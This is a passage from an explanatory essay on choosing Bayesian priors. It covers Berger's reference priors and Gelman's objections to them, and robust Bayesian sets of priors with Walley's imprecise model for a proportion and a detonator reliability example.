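The reference prior is, roughly, the p(θ) that maximizes this quantity as k grows. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) calls the quantity the missing information and makes the definition of a reference prior precise enough to cover improper priors. Berger regards reference priors as a refinement of Jeffreys's rule for problems with several unknowns.

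The best argument for supposedly non-informative priors is that they work well in repeated use. A psychiatrist asked Berger for a 95% interval for the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That chance depends on three proportions, which the psychiatrist had to estimate from small samples. Berger suggested giving each proportion a beta(½, ½) prior, drawing 10,000 times from the three posteriors, calculating the chance from each draw, and taking the middle 95% of the results. The psychiatrist set this up in a spreadsheet in a few hours.

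In simulations with 20 observations per proportion, the interval missed the true value between 2.2% and 2.9% of the time on each side, where 2.5% is ideal. In one of the three cases, a standard method based on log odds missed 0.04% of the time on one side and 4.4% on the other.

Gelman and colleagues object that the theory behind reference priors assumes a strong signal, which is missing from many modern problems, such as the sex-ratio survey. The reference prior for a quantity measured with normal error of known size is flat, so it reproduces the 99.2% probability that attractive parents have more girls. In a 2006 blog post that shares the title of Berger's paper, Gelman says he prefers vague priors that are proper, and suggests adding model checks.

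Berger replies that an objective analysis answers a different question: what the data show under an assumption of minimal prior information. Berger would be comfortable with such an answer even from a single observation, although almost any real opinion would change it. That position is coherent for reporting an experiment, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the next million births, because anyone acting on the forecast would want it to use the birth records too.

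Formal rules also work less well when one prior has to suit every quantity in a model. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) reviews proposals for such a prior and describes them as closer to brainstorming than to a general solution. Berger advises comparing the formal answer with one based on expert opinion, and tracing any large difference to a feature of the expert's prior that people trust.

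### Reporting the whole range

In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst defines the set of all priors that fit the available knowledge, instead of choosing one, and reports the lowest and highest forecasts they produce. Picard and Vander Wiel explain that, on this view, a correct prior exists but nobody can identify it exactly. Peter Walley went further in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, treating the range itself as the accurate description of what somebody believes.

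Walley's later model for a proportion fixes a + b at a number s and lets the prior mean be anything between 0 and 1. After y successes in n trials, the forecast for the next trial runs from

y ÷ (n + s) to (y + s) ÷ (n + s)

With s = 2, the range is 0% to 100% before any data, which is a more natural description of ignorance than any single distribution. After seven successes in ten patients it is 58% to 75%, and after 70 in 100 it is 69% to 71%. The choice of s is still arbitrary, and with s = 1 the range after the same ten patients is 64% to 73%.

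For the detonators, Picard and Vander Wiel built the set of priors from a scientist's estimates. The scientist estimated that half the detonators would go off at a height of 70 cm, to within a factor of 1.2. A single prior matching this would put 16% of its probability below 58 cm and 84% below 84 cm. They accepted any prior of the same family with 5–25% below 58 cm and 75–95% below 84 cm. They did the same for a second quantity, which sets how steep the curve is. The 16 priors came from the extreme corners of the two regions of accepted priors.

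The main objection to using a set of priors is that the set needs a sharp boundary, so two almost identical priors can fall on opposite sides. A set that is too small gives false precision, and one that is too large gives a range of forecasts too wide to use. The range can also widen as data arrive, which statisticians call dilation. Picard and Vander Wiel concede that the boundary is artificial, but reply that a single prior is also a set with a boundary, and an implausibly small one. When the range widens, they advise finding out why, since one cause is an expert whose prior was badly wrong.

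A range of probabilities is sometimes enough for a decision. If the laboratory required a 95% probability that the detonator met the safety standard, every probability from 0.01 to 0.65 would fall short, so the choice among these priors and curves would not change the decision. If it required only 50%, the whole Weibull range would still fall short, but the probit range would include values above and below 50%, and the laboratory would have to settle on a curve and prior or run more tests.
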